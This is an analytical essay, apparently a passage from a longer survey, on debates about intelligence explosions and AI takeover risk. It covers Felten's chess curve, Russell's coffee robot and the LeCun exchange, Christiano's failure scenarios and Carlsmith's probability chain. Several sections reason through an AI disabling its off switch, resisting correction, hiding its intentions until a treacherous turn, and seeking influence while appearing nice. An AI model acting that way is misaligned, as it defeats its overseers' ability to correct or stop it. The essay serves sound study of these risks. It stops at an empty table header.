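Yampolskiy (2015) gives a more practical example in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, his survey of the limits on self-improvement. Some programs rewrite other programs to make them run faster. If such a program rewrites its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. It runs faster but has no new methods for speeding up code, so Yampolskiy didn't count this as recursive self-improvement. He knew of no software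 that could improve itself recursively.

### Problems that outgrow computers

Complexity theory studies how much more work a problem takes as it gets bigger. Suppose solving a problem with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer that is 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If computers double in speed every two years, they can handle one more part every two years. Walsh noted that some algorithms need even more steps than this, and that no amount of speed will make an undecidable problem decidable. For example, no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop running.

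Walsh also anticipated the best reply, which is that these results are mostly about exact answers in the worst case, while AI programs usually look for good answers to ordinary cases. He insisted that some problems are too hard even to solve approximately, but many important ones are not. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. All known exact methods can take impractically long when the list is long. Yet by 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

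Complexity also limits people. Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, observed that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours. This is a good reply to the claim that complexity theory rules out a takeover, but it doesn't address the narrower worry that designing a better mind may itself be a problem whose difficulty rises steeply.

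Ramez Naam had raised that worry by February 2014, when Hertling (2014) published a rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. He claimed that, on this assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objected that the AI could do better by copying itself.

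Naam's figure also conflicts with his own assumptions. If a team at level 1 could build an AI at level 2, that AI could do twice as much work as the team and so build one at level 2.8. The next AIs would reach 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones would approach 4. Naam was therefore wrong that the second AI would be worse than the first, but right that this process levels off, because each AI starts from scratch with the same time and computing power. If each could continue its predecessor's work, or rent more computers as it improved, later AIs could pass level 4.

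### Felten's chess curve

Felten wrote four posts on the subject in January 2018. In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published by Princeton CITP, he argued that machine intelligence won't literally become infinite. Exponential growth is possible but need not be dramatic, since money in a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially and takes 70 years to double.

In the second post, published by Princeton CITP, Felten gave his main evidence, which came from computer chess. From the 1980s on, the computing power available to chess programs and the performance of their algorithms both grew exponentially, yet the programs' Elo ratings rose in an almost straight line for more than 30 years. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were similar, so that a system's rate of improvement was proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. A system at level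 1,000,000 would then improve only twice as fast as one at level 1,000, because its logarithm is 6 instead of 3. After a long time *T*, its intelligence would be roughly proportional to *T* × log(*T*), which is barely faster than linear growth.

Felten found this pattern "very plausible" for machine design but didn't claim to know. He said that people who predict an explosion must explain why the feedback would be stronger than this. That is a fair demand of Good, who had called the explosion unquestionable. Thorstad (2024) made a similar complaint about "undersupported growth assumptions" in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. But the chess record is weak support for Felten's assumption, because it measures how well programs play with better hardware and algorithms, not how well a program could design its successor.

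### Three kinds of growth

Felten's logarithm is one possible relation between a system's intelligence and its rate of improvement. A simple equation covers many others:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*ᵏ

Here *I* is intelligence, *t* is time, and the left side is the rate at which intelligence rises. The exponent *k* determines how much faster a more intelligent system improves. A system that is four times as intelligent as another improves twice as fast if *k* is 0.5, four times as fast if *k* is 1, and eight times as fast if *k* is 1.5. The table shows the results for a system that starts at *I* = 1.

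| *k* | *I* at *t* = 1 | *I* at *t* = 1.9 | *I* at *t* = 10 | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.9 | 11 | Linear |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 | Faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | None: *I* becomes infinite at *t* = 2 | Faster than exponential |

Felten's logarithmic case is slower in the long run than any case in which *k* is above 0. No real system could become infinitely intelligent, so when *k* is above 1 the equation must eventually stop being accurate as the system reaches physical limits. The equation also doesn't fix the unit of time. If one unit is a century, the explosion in the last row takes 200 years. If it is a week, the system in the second row becomes 36 times as intelligent in ten weeks.

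In a simple model of research, *k* depends on whether later discoveries add more or less to a system's intelligence than earlier ones. Suppose the system makes discoveries at a rate proportional to its intelligence. If each discovery adds the same amount to its intelligence, *k* is 1. If each raises its intelligence by 10%, later discoveries add more, and *k* is 2. With diminishing returns, later discoveries add less. If doubling the number of discoveries raises intelligence by 59%, *k* is 0.5, and if it raises intelligence by 41%, *k* is 0. Growth is exponential only when *k* is exactly 1, so in this model even mild diminishing returns rule out exponential growth. This supports Walsh and Felten, though the model leaves out the extra money and hardware that people would probably give to a system that kept improving.

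Felten thought that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the Princeton CITP post. He wrote that the human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, so its doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to about 70. Economic output followed a similar course until about 1950 and has grown roughly exponentially since. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but asked whether there was still room for them to reach 10% or 100% a year. His figures refute Felten's generalization, but we can't infer *k* for AI from them, because they come from a world in which more people could make more discoveries and grow more food.

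### The problem of scale

Several of Felten's readers objected that a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential improvement, because the scale is logarithmic. In the third post, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten accepted that one could replace Elo with an exponential version, which he called ExpElo and which gives the same predictions about who will win. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 Elo points a year, which is an improvement of 33% a year if 400 points count as a tenfold difference.

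He still preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI. But a scale that is convenient for ranking human players may not be the right one for predicting self-improvement. One reader, Sami Liedes, argued that any such number is arbitrary because we know only which player is better. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess", but that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of pictures a program gets wrong. With this reply he gave up much of his best evidence, since the chess curve is a straight line on only one of the two scales.

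Walsh had noticed the same difficulty but called it a "quibble" and assumed that there is some reasonable scale on which to measure intelligence. It is more than a quibble, because changing the scale changes *k*. A system that gains one point a year has a *k* of 0. If the same system is scored as 2 raised to the power of its old score, the new score doubles every year and *k* becomes 1. People who disagree about *k* may therefore still agree about what will happen.

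The choice of scale does not affect the date on which a machine first outplays every human, or first does a year's worth of AI research in a month. The best unit for the growth equation is therefore the ability to do AI research, the unit used in a chart in Naam's second post. With that unit, *k* depends on whether a better researcher also makes the next improvement sooner, which people can try to measure. Neither side had the measurements in 2018, though economists and AI researchers later attempted them.

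Other readers thought that AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess in a few hours, invalidated the straight line. Felten estimated its rating at about 3,500, only 100 points above Stockfish, the best program on his graph. Ken Regan's research suggested that perfect play would rate about 3,600, so progress on either scale would have to level off within a few years. This answers their objection, but one reader was more interested in how AlphaZero had learned, since a program that can teach itself chess might be able to teach itself other things.

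### How far a slow curve can go

Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, reached a peak rating of 2,882. Gwern calculates that Carlsen would get only about 6% of the points against a program rated 3,358, and that, ignoring draws, the program would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Against Felten's perfect player, Carlsen would get less than 2% of the points. Chess programs could therefore improve steadily, approach a ceiling, and still leave people with almost no chance of winning.

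Chess has a known ceiling because perfect moves exist. Nobody knows whether persuasion or military planning has a similar ceiling, or how far above human ability it would be. Walsh saw no reason to think humans are close to the limit of intelligence, but little reason to think the limit is far above them. In his 2015 survey, Yampolskiy listed many limits, including the physics of computers and games such as checkers that programs have already solved. He concluded that present systems were probably very far below the limits, so a machine could look superintelligent to us long before it reached them.

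Felten's fourth post, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, is about how valuable such progress would be. He considered a task, such as recognizing faces, where people's error rate is fixed and AI's keeps falling. AI adds nothing until it matches people. Suppose people make eight mistakes in every hundred answers and the AI's error rate halves each year. The AI eliminates four of the eight mistakes in the first year after it matches people, two more in the second year, and one more in the third. Most of the benefit arrives in a short period, and Felten thought this was far from an intelligence explosion.

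One reader replied that a sudden step past human ability could change life forever if it happened in nearly every field. Felten's model covers one task at a time, and he acknowledged that doing one task better might help with others. He was right that the gains in recognizing faces soon become too small to matter. But a similar jump in hacking or weapons research could be very dangerous even if AI hardly improved afterwards.

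## Would a superintelligence hold to a harmful goal? The dispute of 2017–2019

A machine that far surpasses people at hacking or weapons research is dangerous only if it acts against them, and the arguments about growth curves give no reason to think it would. Between 2015 and 2019, several well-known scientists argued that it wouldn't, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. Stuart Russell answered many of their points in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in a public argument with LeCun on Facebook.

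The two sides often talked past each other, because the reassuring view combines three separate claims:

- Understanding: a superintelligent machine would know what its makers meant.
- Motivation: it would want to do what they meant.
- Correction: if it didn't, its makers would notice and fix it.

Any of these can be true without the others. A con man, for example, understands his victim's wishes very well.

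### Jet planes, shmoos and elephants

In a 2015 answer for Edge, quoted in Shermer's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), Pinker accused pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines" and solve problems without wishing to dominate anyone.

He expanded the argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In the excerpt published in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*, he compared the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes, because they outfly eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find the means to a goal, and that the goal itself comes from somewhere else. Humans have goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers could just as easily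 build something like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Bostrom could have accepted nearly all of this. If intelligence doesn't supply goals, a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. Pinker used this idea to show that such a machine need not be hostile, but it also implies, as Bostrom argued, that the machine need not be kind.

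LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued from evolution in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019) that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. LeCun and Zador inferred that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They added that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct. They still expected people to use AI as a weapon and to lose jobs to it.

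The evolutionary argument is a good answer to *The Terminator*. But male elephants fight to get something else they want, and a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* observed that dominance is usually a means to another end. Power might therefore still be useful to a machine that doesn't desire it for itself. The argument also depends on AI staying free of natural selection. A later version on the website Human Progress says that people domesticate AI rather than letting it evolve, and warns against letting systems evolve in uncontrolled competition. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) still calls it strange that people who debate AI catastrophe give so little attention to natural selection and so much to instrumental convergence.

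### Russell's catalogue

Russell thought that AI researchers had put more effort into denying the risk than into studying it. He collected their objections in a chapter of *Human Compatible* and published a shorter version as a magazine article. Besides his replies to Kelly, it includes these:

| Objection | Russell's reply |
|---|---|
| Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over | Hardly worth refuting |
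| Machines have never killed millions of people | Hardly worth refuting |
| Superhuman robots are probably impossible (AI100, a long-term study of AI) | The study gives no evidence, and betting against human ingenuity is no insurance |
| The danger is too far away (Ng) | If an asteroid were due in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work |
| The fear comes from ignorance (Etzioni) | Turing, Good and Gates were worried too, and they knew about computers |
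| Warnings overlook the benefits (Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg) | An accident could destroy the benefits |
| People can always switch the machine off | It would have thought of that and prevented it |
| Machines won't have bad drives unless people build them in (Pinker and LeCun) | The drives appear anyway, as means to other goals |
| A sufficiently intelligent machine will find the right goals by itself | Better driving doesn't change a car's destination |

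To support his reply about benefits, Russell pointed out that the world added nuclear capacity about a tenth as fast between 1991 and 2010 as just before the Chernobyl accident. He was less fair to AI100. He attacked the claim that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible, but the AI100 report made a narrower claim, dismissing "a race of superhuman robots". The last three rows are about goals and control, and Russell's answers to them all come from an example about coffee.

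### Fetching the coffee

A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on, although nobody gave it a survival instinct. Russell stated this as a mathematical problem in the Facebook argument, which a LessWrong post reproduces as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions that lead to new situations with certain probabilities, and some situations bring rewards. The robot is rewarded only for delivering the coffee. A human might switch it off first, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button removes that risk without reducing the robot's reward, so the best plan includes pressing it whenever the probability of being switched off is above zero.

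Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best plan, since they might fight back or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun objected that nobody smart enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards. He compared doing so to building a car without brakes.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these objections matter. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 5% chance that the human will switch the robot off. The table gives the robot's expected score, first in Russell's version and then with each objection added. It also includes the option of the robot disabling its own off switch.

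| What the robot does | Reward for coffee only | With a 20% chance that people stop a robot that attacks | With a penalty of 100 for harming a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human and the switch alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Switches off the human | 1 | 0.80 | −99 |
| Disables its own off switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zador and LeCun were right that either change makes the attack a bad plan. But the robot still does best by making sure nobody can switch it off. Zador himself had said that an omnipotent robot could protect its switch with a forcefield instead of killing everyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wanted to avoid.

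Engineers could also add a penalty for disabling the switch. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many exceptions to list, and that companies would be under pressure to sell AI before they had got it right. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi was more optimistic than Russell about giving machines human values, though she agreed this was still a research challenge.

LeCun also pointed out that the robot's reason for staying switched on disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of an errand, but not of an open-ended objective such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example from the commenter who began the discussion.

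His more serious objection was that almost no AI system in 2019 worked like Russell's robot. Engineers trained a system to meet an objective, but afterwards it carried out its task without considering that objective, so it couldn't invent a new strategy for meeting it. Russell answered that we can see the results would be bad without knowing how future systems will get better at pursuing fixed objectives. Russell was right about systems that do pursue them. But we can't learn from his proof, or from his earlier argument about badly stated objectives, how likely engineers are to build such a system.

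Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, complains in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody in the debate addressed how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a system will learn to seek it.

### Knowing what people meant

Pinker made a different argument against accidents in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay for *Possible Minds* (2019). He considered an AI that floods a town because its job is to maintain the water level behind a dam. Another AI, assigned to make people happy, learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces and so covers the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He called such stories self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine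 that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people mean. He argued that interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, and that a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the man over its head only in a television comedy.

Like Davis, Pinker was probably right that a machine able to outwit humanity would understand what people meant, and it would surely know that the dam's owners didn't want a flood. But Pinker had himself insisted that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". By the same reasoning, the machine could know what the owners wanted without wanting it too, as Bensinger had told Davis.

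Pinker added that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. That ability prevents harm only if the machine's goals include the right ones. A machine could perfectly balance the dam's water level against electricity generation and still flood the town if nobody had made the residents' safety one of its goals.

His argument works much better for a machine whose goal is to carry out instructions as the speaker intended them. Such a machine becomes safer as it understands people better, and engineers would not have to anticipate every exception. But they would still have to give it that goal. If they trained it by rewarding behaviour that looked right to them, it might learn to make its behaviour look right rather than to do what they intended.

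Brooks made a similar claim in a passage that Russell quotes, arguing that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set it, yet fail to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replied that the machine might well be aware of these problems but wouldn't count them as problems, because people had left them out of its goals, so its understanding wouldn't by itself keep people safe.

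Russell illustrates the distinction with a self-driving car. You can enter any address, and making the car a better driver won't cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. But the car's designers gave it a separate input for its destination, and a mind may not have a separate input for its goals.

### Mitchell on minds that can't be taken apart

Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, an article for the *New York Times*, denied that intelligence and goals can be separated so neatly. She was answering another of Russell's examples, a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level by eliminating people. She thought no machine could combine a computer's speed and programmability with more flexibility than a human mind and still lack common sense.

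In her view, human intelligence is so integrated that nobody can separate it from emotions, desires and a sense of self. If engineers ever build a generally intelligent machine, which she expected to take decades or centuries, they won't be able to insert objectives into it. Its objectives will develop along with its other qualities as it lives in human society, and its common sense and values will restrain how it pursues them.

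She took an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". People's neurons do complex calculations all the time, but people can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. A thinking computer might likewise have no access to the fast arithmetic in its circuits. It could still use a calculator, though, so the example doesn't show that it would be slow at sums.

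Mitchell's argument develops Cegłowski's guess that complex minds have complex motives. Unlike Pinker's argument, it conflicts with Bostrom's view of goals. If she is right, no one could build an agent with superhuman judgment and a childish objective, even if such an agent involves no logical contradiction. She admitted that she couldn't prove this, and neither side had a generally intelligent machine to examine.

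Even so, her conclusion doesn't follow. People with common sense, social judgment and an upbringing in human society have planned wars of conquest, so a machine that acquired its values in the same way might acquire bad ones. Those values may also be hard to remove if nobody can directly insert an objective.

Mitchell disagreed here with the other critics as much as with Russell. Pinker thought that machines are safe because goals are separate from intelligence. Mitchell also thought they are safe, but because the two can't be separated. LeCun expected machines to be much easier to control than people because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly, which Mitchell's theory gives us reason to doubt. You can't combine these arguments into a stronger case, because at least one of them must be wrong.

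### Would trouble come early enough?

Even if a machine understood its makers and didn't care, the makers might notice in time. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, complained that people imagine superintelligence the way Hollywood does, as one new invention in an otherwise unchanged world. In *Bicentennial Man*, a robot serves a family breakfast while the father reads a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, a detective calls an almost human robot from a pay phone.

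Brooks argued that people will have plenty of experience with other intelligent machines before any evil superintelligence exists. Merely annoying machines will come first, then really grumpy ones, then ones somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent than the superintelligence. He expected people to change both the machines and the world along the way.

Brooks also thought that AI would spread slowly. A major manufacturer of factory controls had told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. He called the paper-clip machine that takes over the world's resources a "nutty fantasy", because people will be dealing with the physical wiring for decades. His argument is convincing for factories, but he noted himself that Facebook updates its software almost hourly at hardly any cost. An AI that worked through hacking or persuasion could spread at that speed.

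Pinker cited the safety record of other technologies as evidence for correction. Deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, which he credited to regulations and design changes based on accident statistics. Russell answered that the same culture of safety had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that a safety culture works by having people point out how things can fail, as he was doing. Russell was right that the success of safety work is no argument against doing it, though Pinker was also right that engineers usually fix things step by step and that most technologies became safe without a complete theory in advance.

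LeCun gave an example from Facebook, where he worked. The company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and about two years earlier it had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He said society likewise changes laws and incentives when they have bad effects. Russell thought the example proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both men, since clever people chose a bad objective and then replaced it. But Facebook's software had no way to resist the change, whereas the coffee robot, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, would have a reason to protect its objective.

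Russell wanted to remove this motive by making machines uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates a 90% chance that its plan is worth 1 point to its owner and a 10% chance that it is worth −20, and expects the owner to switch it off only if the plan is bad. If it disables the switch, its expected score is 0.9 − 2, or −1.1. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9, so it has a reason to accept correction. The robot would have to learn the owner's wishes from the owner's behaviour, but Russell had acknowledged in Scientific American that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their behaviour doesn't always reflect what they value.

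LeCun preferred a second machine, designed only to stop the first. He claimed that with similar computing power it would always win, because specialized machines always beat general ones. AlphaZero is a counterexample, because it used a general learning method and had overtaken the best specialized chess program. LeCun also suggested that one AI could help set another's objectives, as in systems where one network makes fake pictures and another tries to detect them. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge never changes, the first network finds something that passes and produces it over and over. A machine built to stop another could have the same weakness if its standards were fixed.

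The critics could still say that engineers would discover all this on weak machines and have time to try other methods. In the LessWrong discussion *Debate between Yann Le Cunn, Stuart Russell and more*, a commenter said Russell needed to show why AI in particular requires a theory first, when trial and error has worked elsewhere. His best reason is the treacherous turn, since engineers have no errors to learn from while a machine hides its intentions. But a machine has to become good at hiding them, and Brooks's grumpy machines might reveal their intentions before any machine gets that good. Whether they would depends on how gradually AI improves and on whether punishing bad behaviour removes the motive or only teaches the machine to conceal it, which nobody could test on the systems of 2019.

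People must also act on what they notice. When LeCun wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such", Russell gave climate change as a counterexample. He argued that nobody designed oil companies to endanger humanity, and people have known about global warming for decades, but the companies successfully resisted correction. Bengio shared this worry about AI, writing that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. Even if good safeguards exist, he wrote, one greedy person could release a machine without them.

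## The case restated, 2018–2026: did it need the disputed premises?

Pinker, LeCun and Mitchell were mostly answering arguments that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made years earlier. By then, several people who took the danger seriously had begun to revise those arguments. One dropped the assumption of a sudden takeoff, another dropped the assumption that the machine would have a goal of its own, and they disagreed about which parts were mistaken. If the revised case is sound, many of the objections of 2014–2019 concern premises it does not need.

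### Christiano's slower disaster

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, published a blog post called "Takeoff speeds". He argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, which would already be changing the world almost as much. It would then be hard for any project to go from obscurity to a decisive strategic advantage. Hanson had raised this objection in 2008, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the post revisited some of his old arguments and added new ones.

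Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards, and Bostrom could have called it "moderate". Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, a definition AI Impacts sets beside Bostrom's. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

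The usual evidence for a jump in AI capability is that humans achieve far more than chimpanzees, even though our brains are very similar. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas engineers will try to make each AI as useful as they can, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise much more smoothly.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky commented on the post passage by passage. He agreed that engineers and evolution aim at different things, but said this was no reason to expect a smooth curve in particular. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew at a fifth of its speed. He also thought early AI might have little effect on the economy even if it was very capable. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time overall when approval takes up most of the process. He expected growth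 to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

Kelly and Chollet had used bottlenecks as a reason for reassurance, but in Yudkowsky's argument bottlenecks make things worse, because people would see fewer signs of what was coming. He then had to explain how the last AI would get past the bottlenecks that held back the others, and he again relied on nanotechnology. Christiano's expectation fits the history of technology better. But the two disagreed mainly about how improvements in AI turn into effects on the world, which neither had measured.

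In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described in two parts how a disaster could follow a gradual takeoff. The first part starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A program can try thousands of ways to reduce reported crime and see which ones work, but it can't learn to reduce actual crime in the same way, because some of the best ways to reduce reported crime just stop people from reporting it. Investors might likewise own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have some influence. People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures until the system became too complicated to correct, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

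Christiano admitted that this would look a lot like corporate lobbying for a while, and that people could reasonably argue about whether it was any worse. The second part is closer to Bostrom's story. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because pleasing its makers is a good way to gain influence. If the makers reward systems that seem nice, they may end up rewarding those best at seeming nice. Such systems would earn money, give sensible advice and attract little notice until people could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, they would stop cooperating.

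This is the treacherous turn spread across many systems, with no single AI far ahead of the rest. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce a system that seeks influence. It seems likely because many goals could lead to influence-seeking. But engineers change their systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was capable enough to benefit from scheming. He thought it "very plausible" that the problem would arise by default, which is a much weaker claim than that it must.

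### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler revised a different part of the argument. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, was then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He kept the intelligence explosion but removed the self-improving agent from it. He argued that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, and will therefore speed up AI research itself.

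In this model, one program searches for better network designs, another tests them, and others monitor the results. Improvement is recursive because better AI goes back into the research, but no program has to rewrite itself or want to become more intelligent. Cegłowski's examples of the lazy roommate and the brain surgeon therefore don't count against it. This doesn't settle how fast the process would go, since even a fully automated laboratory could run into Walsh's diminishing returns.

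Drexler expected the result to be a large collection of AI services rather than a single mind. His main example was translation. A superhuman translator might need extensive knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task ends with each document, so having money or staying switched on would not help with it. He used the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, a very high level can serve a small, temporary one.

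That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone makes a machine seek power. Drexler's further claim, that general agents would offer "no compelling value" because services could do everything agents do, is harder to accept. Someone who wants a year-long project done may not want to divide it into a thousand tasks and check each one, and Graves had already argued that companies would pay for machines that needed less of this. Drexler didn't think services would be safe, and warned that they could help people build dangerous agents, give bad actors new powers, and produce addictive applications. He kept his framework after large language models arrived, and *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* still proposes that general intelligence can belong to a flexible system of services.

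Drexler's revised argument depended on recursive improvement but not on a power-seeking agent. The second part of Christiano's did not need recursive improvement, but it did need systems that seek influence.

### Garfinkel checks the old argument

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Ben Garfinkel asked an audience of effective altruists whether the reasons that had first interested them in AI were still good ones. Garfinkel, also at Bostrom's institute, had co-written the April Fools' paper on supersized machines and was not an obvious ally of Kelly. But he found that the published case for an AI catastrophe still consisted mainly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. These repeatedly described one scenario, in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else, its makers then give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in a way they never intended.

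He thought each part was hard to match to real AI. He saw no clear reason to expect such a jump. He also thought the order of events was wrong, because engineers usually provide feedback first and the machine becomes capable as it learns from it, rather than being given a goal once it is already capable. Nor did he see why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn just because nobody can state them precisely. Machines had learned to recognize faces and fly helicopters, though nobody can state precisely how to do either.

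The last objection resembles Davis's and has the same weakness, that a machine may learn what people prefer without acting on it. The point about order is better because it rules out the simplest paperclip story, in which a factory owner types a goal into a finished superintelligence. But a system could still learn the wrong goal during training, the problem Christiano described the following year.

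Garfinkel told his audience that he was not a technical researcher and that the published arguments were "not decisive". He still thought AI safety was more promising than most other causes, partly because fewer than a hundred people were working on the very long-term problems. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”* agrees that the case needed strengthening and blames a shortage of qualified critics. Researchers such as Ng and LeCun thought the arguments were too obviously wrong to be worth a detailed rebuttal.

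In "A shift in arguments for AI risk" (2019), the blogger Tom Adamczewski observed that Bostrom's detailed argument relied on a discontinuity, a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Newer arguments either did without the jump or concerned other dangers, such as people misusing AI, and nobody had yet developed them as fully as Bostrom had his. This was fair in 2019. Christiano's post is a few pages long and contains no estimate of how likely its scenarios are.

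### Ngo's four claims and Carlsmith's six

Two longer works soon supplied some of the missing detail. Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" (2020) begins by comparing AI to a second intelligent species. Ngo divided the argument into four claims: that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will therefore gain control of humanity's future. He examined the second claim instead of assuming that intelligence brings goals with it. He also discussed how many copies of an AI could cooperate and learn from one another, so its power wouldn't have to come from one exceptional mind.

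In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assigned a probability to each premise in a similar chain. His report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how having power over people would help with those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

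| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of them do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
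| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith supplied the probabilities missing from Shermer's column, and he agreed with Shermer and Winfield that catastrophe was improbable. The two premises he doubted most, the third and fifth, concern whether engineers can make safe systems and whether people can stop unsafe ones. LeCun and Brooks had argued about both. Carlsmith gave each a probability of 40%. A reader who gave each 10% instead would put the probability of catastrophe at about 0.3%.

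In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15%, so that 40% becomes 46% and 80% becomes 92%, is enough to double the result of such a chain. Small reductions compound in the same way, which is a reason to be wary of treating either 5% or 10% as a measurement. Yudkowsky's warning about multiple stages also applies, although Carlsmith knew of the danger and had used conditional probabilities. Carlsmith's estimate also leaves out catastrophes after 2070 and those in which people misuse AI that follows their instructions.

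### Which premises were needed?

When a commenter on *What failure looks like* suggested that the older scenario of a sudden takeover was still plausible, Christiano replied that he regarded fast takeoff as one of several factors that make the risk worse. He wanted readers to separate objections to those factors from objections to there being any risk at all. If he is right, some critics who thought they had refuted the risk had refuted only a factor that makes it worse.

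The table shows whether four versions of the argument needed the disputed premises. "Needed" means that the argument as its author made it fails without the premise. "Helpful" means that the premise makes a catastrophe more likely, but the argument works without it.

| Premise | Bostrom 2014 | Russell 2019 | Christiano 2019 | Carlsmith 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
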